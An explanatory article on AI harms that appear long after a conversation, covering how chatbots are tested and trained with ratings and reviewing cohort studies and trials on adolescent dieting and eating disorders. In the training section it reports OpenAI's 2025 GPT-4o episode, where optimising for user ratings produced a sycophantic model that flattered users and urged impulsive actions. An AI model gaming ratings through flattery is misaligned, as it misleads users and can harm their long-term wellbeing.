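# Detecting and training against AI harms that appear long after the interaction

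## What is a delayed harm, and why might an AI developer never see it?

A delayed harm is damage from an interaction that becomes observable only weeks, months or years after the interaction ends. Such harms are familiar in medicine, where the damage from a drug or a habit can take decades to show. They now matter for artificial intelligence because people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships, and some of the advice may feel helpful that day but cause harm much later. Developers judge the advice mainly by evidence that arrives early, from tests they run before release and from users' reactions during or just after a conversation.

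Consider a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for a weight-loss plan. The chatbot writes one, in a friendly tone. She likes it, presses the thumbs-up button and follows it. In the first weeks she loses some weight and comes back to ask for variations. Three years later a doctor diagnoses an eating disorder. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that she would not have fallen ill without the plan. (Whether dieting has this effect on real adolescents is a matter of dispute among researchers.)

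| When | What happens to her | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | She asks for a plan and reads it | The full text of request and answer |
| Same conversation | She likes the answer | A thumbs-up, if she bothers to press it |
| Following weeks | She loses some weight and wants variations | Return visits, and whatever she types in them |
| Following months | Food and weight begin to preoccupy her | Perhaps more visits, perhaps none |
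| Years later | A doctor diagnoses an eating disorder | Normally nothing |

A developer can easily misread the return visits. The usage statistics may be the same whether a teenager comes back because the plan suits her or because she can no longer stop thinking about her weight.

A developer might learn of her diagnosis if she tells the chatbot about it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also describe a Health tab, where users who have connected their health information can ask for explanations of a chart or record. A developer could therefore hold both the plan and the diagnosis for some users. Someone would still have to link the two across several years, and users who connect their records probably differ from those who don't.

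### How developers test a model

Developers evaluate a model by scoring its answers to a set of requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested models at the time. Staff first ran the model on prepared datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experts also talked to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations came next. Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by a malicious user, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Finally, a small number of users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

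Safety tests have since become more elaborate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public account of how it tested its model Claude Fable 5.1, reports results for single requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, with disordered eating among the subjects. The score is the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. For longer conversations, policy experts write a persona with goals and tactics, another AI model plays that person, and the grade covers the whole exchange. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes using language models to check whether an answer contains anything that company policy disallows.

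Tests with simulated users can catch a delayed harm only if someone has foreseen it, because they score text and the simulation ends with the last message. For example, a grader who knows about eating disorders can mark down a plan that looks dangerous for a 15-year-old.

### How ratings become behaviour

Ratings also shape the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In the standard version, people first compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model on those choices. This reward model gives every answer a numerical score, *r*, and the training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices well. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

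1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88% chance. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read the answers. In practice, the reward can combine several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and notes that the relative weights affect the result.

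Raters might compare the teenager's plan with a duller answer that asks why she wants to lose weight and suggests she talk to a doctor. If most raters pick the plan, the reward model learns to score plans like it higher, and the chatbot learns to write more of them. Her diagnosis can affect this training only if a rater anticipates it.

The score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real goal, which is that the user ends up better off. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once it is optimised. Users may rate an answer highly because it helps them or just because it pleases them. A high rating may still be a fair sign of help as long as nobody selects answers by their ratings. But training selects strongly for high ratings, so it reinforces whatever raises the score, including flattery.

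OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. One of several changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views or plans whether or not they merit it. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model had done well on the prepared tests, and users in the A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

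OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could tell by Sunday that something was wrong. It found out that quickly because the fault was visible in the answers and many people were reading them. A weight-loss plan that causes harm three years later may show no such sign in the first year.

### Four obstacles

Four things can prevent the developer from learning about the teenager's illness: delay, rarity, difficulty of attribution and invisibility. They often occur together, but some invented cases show that any of them can occur alone.

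A harm is delayed when it occurs after the developer has collected its data. For example, a chatbot might tell everyone who asks that they don't need to file a certain tax form, and a year later they all receive a penalty notice citing that form. The harm is common and the victims know that the chatbot's advice caused it, but ratings collected on the day of the conversation could not have reflected it.

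A harm can also be immediate and obvious but rare. Suppose a chatbot leaves sesame off the list of allergens in a recipe. The few users who are allergic react within minutes and know why, but everyone else is unaffected, so the average rating barely changes. Small trials can easily miss rare harms. If an answer harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 500 users would have a 61% chance of including no cases (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

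Attribution is the problem of separating the effect of the advice from the effects of other causes that act between the advice and the outcome. For example, a chatbot might recommend late-evening study to thousands of students during exam week. Most of them sleep badly that same night, report it, and suspect the schedule. But nerves, coffee and phones would have kept many of them awake anyway, so the developer can't tell from the complaints how much the schedule contributed.

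A harm is invisible when the user never connects it to the advice and so never reports it. For example, a chatbot might steer every shopper to the more expensive of two identical products. Each shopper loses money immediately, and anyone could prove it by comparing the prices, but the shoppers are content and rate the answer highly.

The 15-year-old's case has all four. Her illness appears years after the plan, and most teenagers who receive a similar plan will not develop an eating disorder. Friends, family, sport, illness and other advice about food can also affect her eating before the diagnosis. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for its *Spotlight on Health* (2026). In that survey, 35% said that something on social media had influenced a decision to change what or how much they ate in the past three months. The girl may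 well remember the plan as the diet that worked.

These obstacles need different remedies. Waiting longer addresses delay but not attribution, which requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the advice. Having more users helps with rarity but does not solve invisibility, because people who see no connection between the advice and the harm will not report one.

### Models last months, outcomes take years

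The delay matters more because a model is usually replaced before the evidence comes in. The table shows how long several recent models were in use, some in ChatGPT and some through the API, which other companies use to build models into their own products.

| Model and channel | From | Until | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months |
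| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 5½ months |
| GPT-5 in the API | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 in the API | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the API | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, except for the planned retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. OpenAI publishes a separate list of API shutdowns. The Claude dates are in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Where an API model's start date was missing, the table uses the date in the model's version name, which can differ slightly from the release date.

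Even these figures overstate how stable the model is for a user. GPT-4o kept its name for 21 months, but in its first year OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. A teenager with a free account can't choose when the model changes. Quartz (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 Instant had become ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, free accounts began moving to GPT-6 Luna on 8 October. Releasebot recorded that OpenAI changed the free version again three weeks later, partly to make it less flattering. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, OpenAI automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so a single long chat about dieting can contain advice from more than one model.

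Some outcomes, by contrast, take years to appear. At about six months per model, some six generations would pass in the three years between the teenager's plan and her diagnosis. Cohort studies, which follow a group over time and compare later outcomes of people who differed earlier, have tracked adolescent dieters for up to 15 years. Retiring a model also cuts off researchers who are still studying it, which Anthropic itself lists as a drawback, and the company promises only 60 days' notice. It has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point.

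Late evidence is still useful despite the mismatch. If researchers learned in 2029 that a certain kind of plan had harmed teenagers in 2026, the finding would come too late to protect the people who used the old model, but it would apply to any later model that writes the same kind of plan. Someone would have to show that the later model does this, which requires a record of what the old model wrote and to whom.

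### Why dieting makes a useful test case

Many teenagers try to lose weight, and many ask AI about diet or health. Nearly 48% of teenagers aged 16 and over had tried to lose weight in the past year, according to a January study cited by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. In NORC's survey, about 45% of teenagers had asked an AI tool about diet or nutrition in the past three months, though only 8% did so often or very often, and the question covered far more than weight loss. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, found that more than half of the children who use AI had asked it for health or body advice.

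The advice also looks ordinary. A request for a diet plan is nothing like a request for help with a weapon, and the answer may resemble a magazine article. Whether the plan is dangerous depends heavily on who is asking and what she does with it over the following months, and someone reading the transcript can only guess at both.

Dieting is in one respect an easier case than most, because clinicians know eating disorders well and developers already test for them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18 than its predecessor did. Developers would have no such tests for a late harm without a name or a diagnosis. If the existing methods miss damage from dieting advice, they are unlikely to do better with harms like that.

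Unlike most subjects of chatbot advice, dieting also has long cohort studies. The longest began before chatbots of this kind existed, so they can show what happened to teenagers who dieted, but not how much a chatbot's plan adds to what those teenagers would have done anyway.

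## What happened to adolescents who dieted when researchers followed them for years?

Girls who dieted were more likely than other girls to develop an eating disorder within months. Teenagers of both sexes who dieted tended to gain more weight over the next ten years than those who did not. This evidence comes from cohort studies, in which participants report their dieting before anyone knows who will fall ill. Patients asked after a diagnosis may remember their dieting differently because of the illness. But the researchers don't decide who diets, so dieters may have differed from the start in ways that also raise their risk, and the studies don't establish that dieting itself causes these outcomes.

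Several of these studies measure both dieting and unhealthy weight-control behaviours, and a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. In Project EAT, a long-running cohort study in Minnesota, the survey defined dieting as "changing the way you eat so you can lose weight", which covers mild changes as well as drastic ones. The researchers classed risky ways of trying to lose weight as unhealthy weight-control behaviours. Participants were given a list of these and marked any they had used in the past year.

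### Eating disorders within months

*Onset of adolescent eating disorders* (Patton, Selzer and colleagues, 1999) followed 1,947 students from 44 secondary schools in Victoria, Australia. The students were 14 or 15 at the start and answered questions six times, at six-month intervals, until they were about 17. The researchers counted students as having an eating disorder if they met two of the official criteria for anorexia nervosa or bulimia nervosa, fewer than a full diagnosis requires. They used nine questions to grade each student's dieting as absent, moderate or severe. At about 15, 60% of the girls dieted moderately and 8% severely, compared with 29% and 0.5% of the boys.

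Over the two years after the second wave, 33 girls developed an eating disorder for the first time. Their rate was 21.8 new cases per 1,000 person-years, where a person-year is one participant at risk for one year. This means about 2% of the girls fell ill each year. The boys' rate was 6.0, based on eight cases.

A relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. The table gives the relative risks for girls, with non-dieters as the comparison group, and the chance of falling ill within a year.

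| Girls' level of dieting | Relative risk of a new eating disorder | Chance of one within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (comparison group) | Under 1 in 500 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 in 40 |
| Severe | 18 | Almost 1 in 5 |

The two columns don't quite match, since 1 in 40 is more than 12 times 1 in 500, not five times. This is probably because the relative risks come from a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the girls, such as their psychiatric symptoms, while the chances in the last column are unadjusted.

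The relative risks are also based on very few cases. Of the girls who fell ill, 65% had been dieting moderately at the previous wave and 32% severely, so about 3%, or roughly one girl, had not been dieting. If there had been two such girls, both relative risks would have been about half as large. The steep rise in risk from no dieting to severe dieting is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figure of 18.

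About two thirds of the new eating disorders in the Victorian study arose among girls who dieted moderately. The risk to any one moderate dieter looks fairly low, since 1 in 40 developed an eating disorder in the following year, but nearly eight times as many girls dieted moderately as severely. A chatbot that refused only the most drastic requests would still give diet plans to the group in which most of the cases arose.

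Girls with the most symptoms of common psychiatric disorders also had nearly seven times the risk of developing an eating disorder as those with the fewest, after the researchers accounted for dieting. Girls who both dieted severely and had many such symptoms had a 28% chance of developing an eating disorder within a year. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 14% to 56%.

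Although the study lasted three years, the 18-fold and fivefold risks refer to illness within six months of the report of dieting. They don't show whether a girl who dieted at 15 was still at higher risk at 25. All the new cases were partial forms of bulimia. Patton and colleagues point out that in severe dieters the process leading to an eating disorder may already have begun. If dieting does cause some of these cases, they could appear while the chatbot model that wrote the diet plan is still in use.

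### Weight gain and binge eating over five to fifteen years

Project EAT covers much longer periods, though its long-term results mostly concern weight and eating habits, not diagnosed illness. Researchers at the University of Minnesota first surveyed 4,746 pupils at 31 schools in the Minneapolis–St Paul area in 1998–99. They surveyed participants again after about 5, 10 and 15 years.

*Obesity, disordered eating, and eating disorders in a longitudinal study of adolescents* (2006) reports five-year results for 2,516 participants. It compares adolescents who used unhealthy weight-control behaviours with those who used no weight-control behaviours at all.

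| Outcome five years later | Odds ratio, girls | Odds ratio, boys |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Binge eating with loss of control | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Extreme weight-control behaviours | 2.5 | 4.8 |

"Extreme" refers to the most dangerous behaviours on the researchers' list. None of the figures in the table is a result for dieting.

An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a relative risk. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% risk means odds of one to three. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If 25% of the girls in the comparison group were overweight after five years, an odds ratio of 2.7 would mean that 47% of the girls in the other group were overweight, which is 1.9 times the risk. The study's summary describes these odds ratios as "approximately three times greater risk", which is too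 high for an outcome this common. About a quarter of the original participants were overweight at the start. The two measures are nearly equal for rare outcomes. In the Victorian cohort, risks of 1 in 40 and 1 in 500 give a risk ratio of 12.5 and an odds ratio of 12.8.

In Project EAT, adolescents who dieted and those who used unhealthy weight-control behaviours both had two to three times the risk of being overweight five years later, according to a later summary by Neumark-Sztainer, Wall and colleagues (2011), *Dieting and Disordered Eating Behaviors from Adolescence to Young Adulthood*. Binge eating may be one reason. In *Why Does Dieting Predict Weight Gain in Adolescents?*, Neumark-Sztainer, Wall and colleagues (2007) found that girls who dieted had increased binge eating at the second survey.

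The differences in weight were still there after ten years. *Dieting and unhealthy weight control behaviors during adolescence* (2012) reported changes in body mass index (BMI), which relates weight to height, for 1,902 participants. Females who had used unhealthy weight-control behaviours at both of the first two surveys gained 4.63 BMI units over the decade, compared with 2.29 for females who had not used them. The researchers adjusted for BMI at the start, so starting weight alone does not explain the gap. Dieting at both surveys also predicted larger gains in both males and females, and the pattern held among participants who had not been overweight at the start.

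Such repeated behaviour was common. The publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine* summarised Project EAT data on 1,714 participants. Among them, 38% of girls and 10% of boys reported dieting both at the start and five years later, and 44% of girls and 19% of boys reported unhealthy weight-control behaviours at both times.

At 15 years, the evidence on weight is harder to tie to dieting. In *Disordered Eating Behaviors and 15-year Trajectories in Body Mass Index*, Yoon, Mason and colleagues (2020) scored 1,230 participants by how many of seven attitudes and behaviours they had reported as adolescents. Participants with higher scores had higher BMIs over the following 15 years, even after adjustment for BMI at the start. But the score counts frequent dieting along with overeating and the importance people attach to their weight, so the result doesn't isolate dieting.

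*Fifteen-year Weight and Disordered Eating Patterns Among Community-based Adolescents* (2018) covers 1,091 participants who were not overweight at the start. Nearly half became overweight at some point, and those who never did had the lowest rates of dieting and of unhealthy weight-control behaviours. But the surveys recorded dieting and weight at the same intervals, and some people may have dieted because they were already gaining weight.

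### Many teenage dieters still diet as adults

Dieting at 30 matters here because a behaviour that lasts for years gives any harm more time to develop, although dieting is not in itself an injury.

Neumark-Sztainer and colleagues followed 2,287 Project EAT participants for ten years to see whether dieting and other weight-control behaviours persisted. Among participants who were about 16 at the start, those who dieted were more likely to diet at about 26 than those who had not, with a relative risk of 1.6 for girls and 2.3 for boys. For unhealthy weight-control behaviours, the relative risk was 1.7 for girls and 2.1 for boys. Persistence was weaker among participants who were about 13 at the start, with relative risks between 1.3 and 1.6 for dieting and unhealthy weight-control behaviours. The relative risk for extreme behaviours among the younger boys was close to 1, but so few of them reported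 these behaviours that the confidence interval, 0.11 to 10.02, was too wide to show whether the risk rose or fell.

By the 15-year survey, the participants were about 31. *Patterns of weight control behavior persisting beyond young adulthood* (Haynos, Wall and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 1,455 people who had answered all four surveys. Dieting had become more common since adolescence, rising from 55.5% to 65.4% of women and from 22.9% to 43.8% of men. Unhealthy weight-control behaviours had fallen slightly among women, from 56.4% to 53.5%, and risen among men, from 29.2% to 37.9%.

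Haynos and colleagues also checked whether the same people continued these behaviours. Of those who dieted at about 25, 81% of the women and 73% of the men were dieting six years later. Unhealthy weight-control behaviours persisted in 68% of the women and 63% of the men who had used them. Most people who reported extreme behaviours at 25 had stopped by 31, though 45% of the women and 24% of the men still reported them.

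A birth cohort from Brisbane shows a similar pattern. Aloufi, Najman and Mamun (2026), in *The Impact of Adolescent Body Weight Misclassification on Dieting Behaviour*, used data on 1,132 people whose mothers joined the study while pregnant in the early 1980s. Dieting rose from 19% at age 14 to 37% at 21 and 48% at 30. Of those who dieted at 14, 72% were dieting at 21, compared with 28% of those who had not. The relative risk is 72/28, or about 2.6. The odds ratio is (72/28) / (28/72), or about 6.6, so mistaking it for a relative risk would greatly overstate the difference.

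Some of the rise with age may come from a change in how the study measured dieting. The researchers counted 14-year-olds who said they "rarely" dieted as non-dieters, but at ages 21 and 30, a single diet in the past year counted as dieting. The study also couldn't separate healthy from unhealthy dieting, and it tracked later dieting rather than illness.

Aloufi and colleagues focused mainly on teenagers who misjudged their own weight. Those who overestimated it had about three times the odds of dieting at 14. At 21 and 30 the difference was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for family background and other factors. But these teenagers were more likely than others to report dieting at all three ages.

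### Younger children and newer cohorts

The largest of these studies, *Relation between dieting and weight change among preadolescents and adolescents* (2003), followed 8,203 girls and 6,769 boys in the United States, aged 9 to 14 in 1996, for up to three years. At the start, 29.5% of the girls and 16% of the boys dieted at least occasionally. These children later gained slightly more weight than the others. Girls who dieted frequently gained 0.05 standard deviations of BMI more than non-dieters of the same age, enough to move an average girl from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. For boys the difference was 0.07, whether they dieted often or seldom.

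In the same study, girls who dieted frequently had 12.4 times the odds of binge eating that non-dieters had, and infrequent dieters had 5.1 times the odds. These figures describe an association between the two behaviours and don't show which came first, so unlike the weight results, they aren't evidence of what happened to dieters later.

Nagata, Al-Shoaibi and colleagues followed 7,111 American children aged 10 to 12 for one year (*Eating disorder symptoms are prospectively associated with higher BMI percentile*, 2026). They asked parents about symptoms of eating disorders, not about dieting. Boys with binge-eating symptoms were 3.65 percentile points higher in BMI a year later than boys without them, after adjustment for their earlier BMI. Among girls, none of the symptoms predicted a significant difference. Some of the results come from very small groups, such as the 15 boys whose parents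 reported that their son worried a lot about gaining weight. Children with a higher BMI in the first year also had greater odds of symptoms in the second.

Two other studies from 2026 looked at eating disorders themselves. *The Relationship Between Premorbid Weight Status and Eating Disorder Onset in Adolescents* (Tavella, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,333 Australian students aged 11 to 19 who had no eating disorder at the start. Students who had been on a very strict diet in the month before the first survey had 1.34 times the odds of a probable eating disorder a year later. The confidence interval, 0.84 to 2.13, includes both no difference and a doubling of the odds.

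That is far below the relative risks from Victoria, but the two analyses differ. Tavella and colleagues compared any strict dieting with none, and they adjusted for psychological distress and worries about weight and shape. Patton and colleagues separated severe from moderate dieting and did not adjust for worries about weight. If such worries lead people both to diet and to fall ill, adjusting for them should lower the risk attributed to dieting.

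Yamamiya and Stice (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Risk Factors and Prodromal Symptoms*, found a clearer link between restrictive eating and later eating disorders. They analysed 1,883 girls and women, aged 20 on average, who had joined trials of programmes to improve body image. Trained assessors interviewed them every year for three years, and 17.4% developed an eating disorder. Among White participants, each extra point on a five-point scale of restrictive eating multiplied the odds of developing one by 2.37, and the figure did not differ significantly in the other ethnic groups. But everyone in the sample already had concerns about her body, and the scale includes an item about wanting to be thin, so it measures attitudes as well as dieting.

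### Weak points in the data

Most of these results depend on what participants reported. Patton and colleagues weighed their students at school, but Project EAT used self-reported height and weight for its long-term results. People may forget a diet from ten months ago or prefer not to mention it. Patton and colleagues suspected that students with anorexia were especially likely to avoid a survey about weight and eating, which would make the disorder look rarer than it was.

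Drop-out is a bigger problem in the longest studies. Project EAT still had 48% of its original participants after ten years, and the 15-year analysis used 31%. Those who left were more likely to be male, non-white and overweight, and less likely to have reported unhealthy weight-control behaviours. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the replies, so that if only a quarter of a certain kind of participant answered, each of their replies counted four times. This restores the original mix of sexes, ethnic groups and other recorded characteristics. It can't correct for differences that the first survey didn't record. For example, people who later became ill may have been less willing to reply.

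Definitions also vary between studies, and sometimes within one. The Project EAT researchers counted extreme behaviours separately from unhealthy ones in their 2011 paper, but included them in the unhealthy category in 2018. Rates of illness are even harder to compare. About 2% of girls a year developed an eating disorder in the Victorian cohort, compared with 14% in a single year in Tavella and colleagues' sample, which included boys. Some of the difference may reflect a real increase between the 1990s and 2018, but the later study also counted more kinds of disorder, including binge eating disorder.

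None of the studies measured advice from a chatbot. Even Tavella and colleagues (2026) used data from 2017 and 2018. The closest substitute is a Project EAT analysis of magazines, *Is dieting advice from magazines helpful or harmful?* (2007). Girls who most often read articles about dieting and weight loss had twice the odds of unhealthy weight-control behaviours five years later, and three times the odds of extreme ones, compared with girls who didn't read them. These figures adjust for the girls' earlier weight-control behaviours, their BMI and how much importance they gave to their weight. Frequent readers also reported more healthy weight-control behaviours. The researchers found no significant association among boys.

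Reading a magazine article about dieting is in some ways like asking a chatbot for a diet plan, because the exposure is advice and not just the decision to diet. But the magazine figures don't give a reliable estimate of a chatbot's effect, because a chatbot can write a plan for one girl and revise it whenever she asks, while a magazine prints the same article for every reader.

The table shows what each study measured. The sizes for Project EAT are the numbers of participants in each analysis, so the same people appear in several rows.

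| Study | Size | Follow-up | Exposure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patton and colleagues | 1,947 | 3 years, every 6 months | Moderate or severe dieting | New eating disorder |
| Project EAT, five-year results | 2,516 | 5 years | Dieting; unhealthy weight-control behaviours | Overweight, binge eating, extreme behaviours |
| Project EAT, magazine readers | 2,516 | 5 years | Reading articles about dieting | Unhealthy and extreme weight-control behaviours |
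| Project EAT, ten-year weight results | 1,902 | 10 years | Dieting; unhealthy weight-control behaviours | Change in BMI |
| Neumark-Sztainer and colleagues (Project EAT) | 2,287 | 10 years | Dieting; unhealthy weight-control behaviours | The same behaviour in adulthood |
| Haynos and colleagues (Project EAT) | 1,455 | 15 years | Dieting; unhealthy weight-control behaviours | The same behaviour at about 31 |
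| Yoon and colleagues (Project EAT) | 1,230 | 15 years | Number of disordered eating behaviours | BMI over time |
| Project EAT, 15-year weight patterns | 1,091 | 15 years | Dieting; unhealthy weight-control behaviours | Becoming or staying overweight |
| US children aged 9 to 14 | 14,972 | Up to 3 years | Frequent or infrequent dieting | Change in BMI for age and sex |
| Aloufi and colleagues | 1,132 | 16 years, from age 14 | Dieting; misjudging one's own weight | Later dieting |
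| Nagata and colleagues | 7,111 | 1 year | Symptoms of eating disorders | BMI percentile |
| Tavella and colleagues | 1,333 | 1 year | Strict dieting in the past month | Probable eating disorder |
| Yamamiya and Stice | 1,883 | 3 years | Score for restrictive eating | New eating disorder |

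## Did the dieting cause the later harm?

The cohort studies can't establish whether dieting caused the later harm, because the higher rate of illness among dieters has at least two other possible explanations. In most trials that put people on diets, symptoms of eating disorders fell or stayed the same. But those trials screened and supervised their participants, so they are weaker evidence about a teenager who diets alone.

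### Two other explanations

Confounding is a link between exposure and outcome that arises because a third factor influences both. For example, a strong tendency to overeat could lead some teenagers to diet and separately lead them to binge eating and bulimia. In the invented figures below, dieting has no effect on anyone's risk.

| Girls | Number | Fall ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tendency to overeat, diet | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
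| Strong tendency to overeat, don't diet | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Weak tendency, diet | 1,600 | 16 | 1% |
| Weak tendency, don't diet | 6,400 | 64 | 1% |

A survey that recorded only dieting would find 136 cases among 2,800 dieters (4.9%) and 144 among 7,200 non-dieters (2%). The dieters would have 2.4 times the risk, even though dieting harmed none of them.

Children who go on to diet already differ from other children years beforehand. In *Adolescent eating disorder behaviours and cognitions*, children with a higher BMI at age 10 had greater odds of dieting at 14. The odds ratio for each step on a standardised scale was 1.36 for girls and 1.80 for boys. Girls who were unhappier with their bodies at 10 were also more likely to diet. But BMI could confound the link between dieting and binge eating only if it also influenced binge eating, and BMI at 10 did not predict binge eating in girls at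 14 (odds ratio 0.98). Early weight is therefore a plausible explanation for why dieters weigh more later, but a weaker one for why they binge. Patton and colleagues likewise found that BMI did not predict new eating disorders after they accounted for dieting and psychiatric symptoms.

Researchers can adjust for a confounder if they have measured it. A tendency to overeat is harder to measure than weight, so adjusting for BMI may leave much of that tendency's influence in place.

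Reverse causation means that the supposed outcome, or an early stage of it, produces the supposed cause. A girl in the first months of an eating disorder may restrict her food because of the illness. If she fills in a survey then, researchers record her as a severe dieter who is not yet ill, and six months later as a new case. Patton and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their study counted a girl who met only one diagnostic criterion as healthy. One check is to exclude cases that appear in the first year or two after the report of dieting and see whether the extra risk remains, but the Victorian cohort had too few new cases for this to be very informative.

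The relative risks give some indication of which explanation is more likely. A single confounder could explain all of an 18-fold risk only if it were at least 18 times as common among severe dieters as among non-dieters and raised the risk of illness at least 18-fold. Few general traits are that strongly linked to both dieting and illness, but an early-stage eating disorder could be, because it leads to severe dieting and to a later diagnosis. Ordinary confounding could explain more of the fivefold risk for moderate dieters, because a much weaker factor would be enough.

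In Victoria, eating disorders were more common in schools where more pupils dieted, and the link grew stronger as the rate of dieting rose. This is hard to explain by looking only at the individual girl, because her appetite doesn't determine how many of her schoolmates diet. But schools differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only a single point in time.

### Stice's argument

The American psychologist Eric Stice has argued that dieting is probably not a cause of bulimic illness at all. His argument has four steps:

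1. People who say they diet are more likely to develop bulimic symptoms later.
2. Their answers may not reflect how much they actually restrict their food.
3. When experimenters assign people to diets, bulimic symptoms fall.
4. So self-reported dieting probably marks a risk without causing it.

Few researchers dispute that dieting predicts later eating disorders. Stice's *Ethnicity may be linked to thin body preoccupation and social pressure* comments on a study that followed 1,103 American schoolgirls for four years. Thirty-two developed a full or partial eating disorder, and self-reported dieting was among the predictors.

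For the second step, Stice cites observational data from four studies in which self-reported dieting did not match real restriction. Stewart, Martin and Williamson (2022), in *The Complicated Relationship between Dieting, Dietary Restraint, Caloric Restriction, and Eating Disorders*, similarly distinguish intending to eat less from actually eating less, and note that most of the research linking restraint to eating disorders measured the intention. Researchers who analysed the questions in five common questionnaires together found three distinct factors, including preoccupation with dieting.

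Stice and Shaw (2017), in *Dieting and the Eating Disorders*, propose that a tendency to overeat leads to both dieting and eating disorders, as in the invented example above. Some later data fit this idea. *Relationships of eating behaviors with psychopathology, brain maturation and genetic risk* compared groups with different eating styles from age 14 to 23. Emotional or uncontrolled eaters showed a greater rise than healthy eaters in dieting between 14 and 16, and in binge eating up to 23. A common cause would produce this pattern, but so would early dieting that led to bingeing.

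Stice and Shaw say their conclusion doesn't cover extreme dietary restriction, which makes food more rewarding and appears to make binge eating more likely.

The second step also limits what the third can prove. If teenagers who say they diet are mostly not eating less, any harm may come from repeatedly trying and failing, or from the preoccupation. A trial in which people successfully eat less under guidance doesn't test either possibility. Stice's argument therefore defends eating less better than it defends what teenagers call dieting.

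### What happened when researchers assigned people to diets

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people to conditions by chance, so at the start the groups differ only by luck, even in traits nobody has measured. A later difference can therefore be attributed to the diet rather than to confounding or reverse causation.

*Effects of a Weight Maintenance Diet on Bulimic Symptoms* (Stice, Presnell and colleagues, 2005) reports one of the few such trials in adolescents, with 188 girls. The diet was meant to keep weight stable, not to reduce it. Stice and Shaw conclude in their review that both weight-loss and weight-maintenance diets reduced eating disorder symptoms in experiments. They also consider whether participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which is a real possibility when the outcome is measured by questionnaire and everyone knows who is on the diet.

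Another objection is that people in trials follow better diets than people at home. Presnell, Stice and Tristan (2008) tried to address this in *Experimental investigation of the effects of naturalistic dieting on bulimic symptoms*. They told half of 157 women who dieted from time to time to diet in their usual way, and the other half to eat as they did when not dieting. After four weeks, bulimic symptoms didn't differ overall between the groups, but dieting reduced bulimic symptoms among women who had few depressive symptoms at the start. The dieters didn't lose a significant amount of weight, although they avoided the gain seen in the other group.

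This trial comes closest to testing dieting alone, and it found no harm on average. But it lasted only four weeks, and the women had all dieted before, so anyone whom a first diet had made seriously ill was unlikely to be among them. The trial therefore can't show what a first diet does to a 15-year-old.

A longer trial shows why the timing of measurement matters. In *Dieting and the development of eating disorders in obese women* (2004), researchers assigned 123 women to one of two diets or to a programme that discouraged dieting. At week 20, the groups did not differ in the number of women who binged. At week 28, binge eating was significantly more common in the group on the stricter diet. The difference had gone by week 40 and was still absent at week 65. No participant met the criteria for binge-eating disorder at any point. The researchers would have missed the rise if they had stopped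 at week 20, or not known it was temporary if they had stopped at week 28.

The most demanding trial was CALERIE 2, described by Stewart and colleagues. It assigned 218 adults aged 21 to 51 to two years of either eating less or eating as usual, with twice as many in the first group. About half were of normal weight, whereas most earlier trials had enrolled overweight people. Those assigned to eat less did so, and their restraint scores rose. Binge eating and concerns about body shape fell, and nobody in either group developed an eating disorder.

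The absence of cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 145 people were in the group that ate less. Even if eating less had raised the two-year risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100, a group of that size would have had a 23% chance of including no cases (0.99^145 ≈ 0.23). The fall in binge eating is better evidence, because every participant contributes to an average score.

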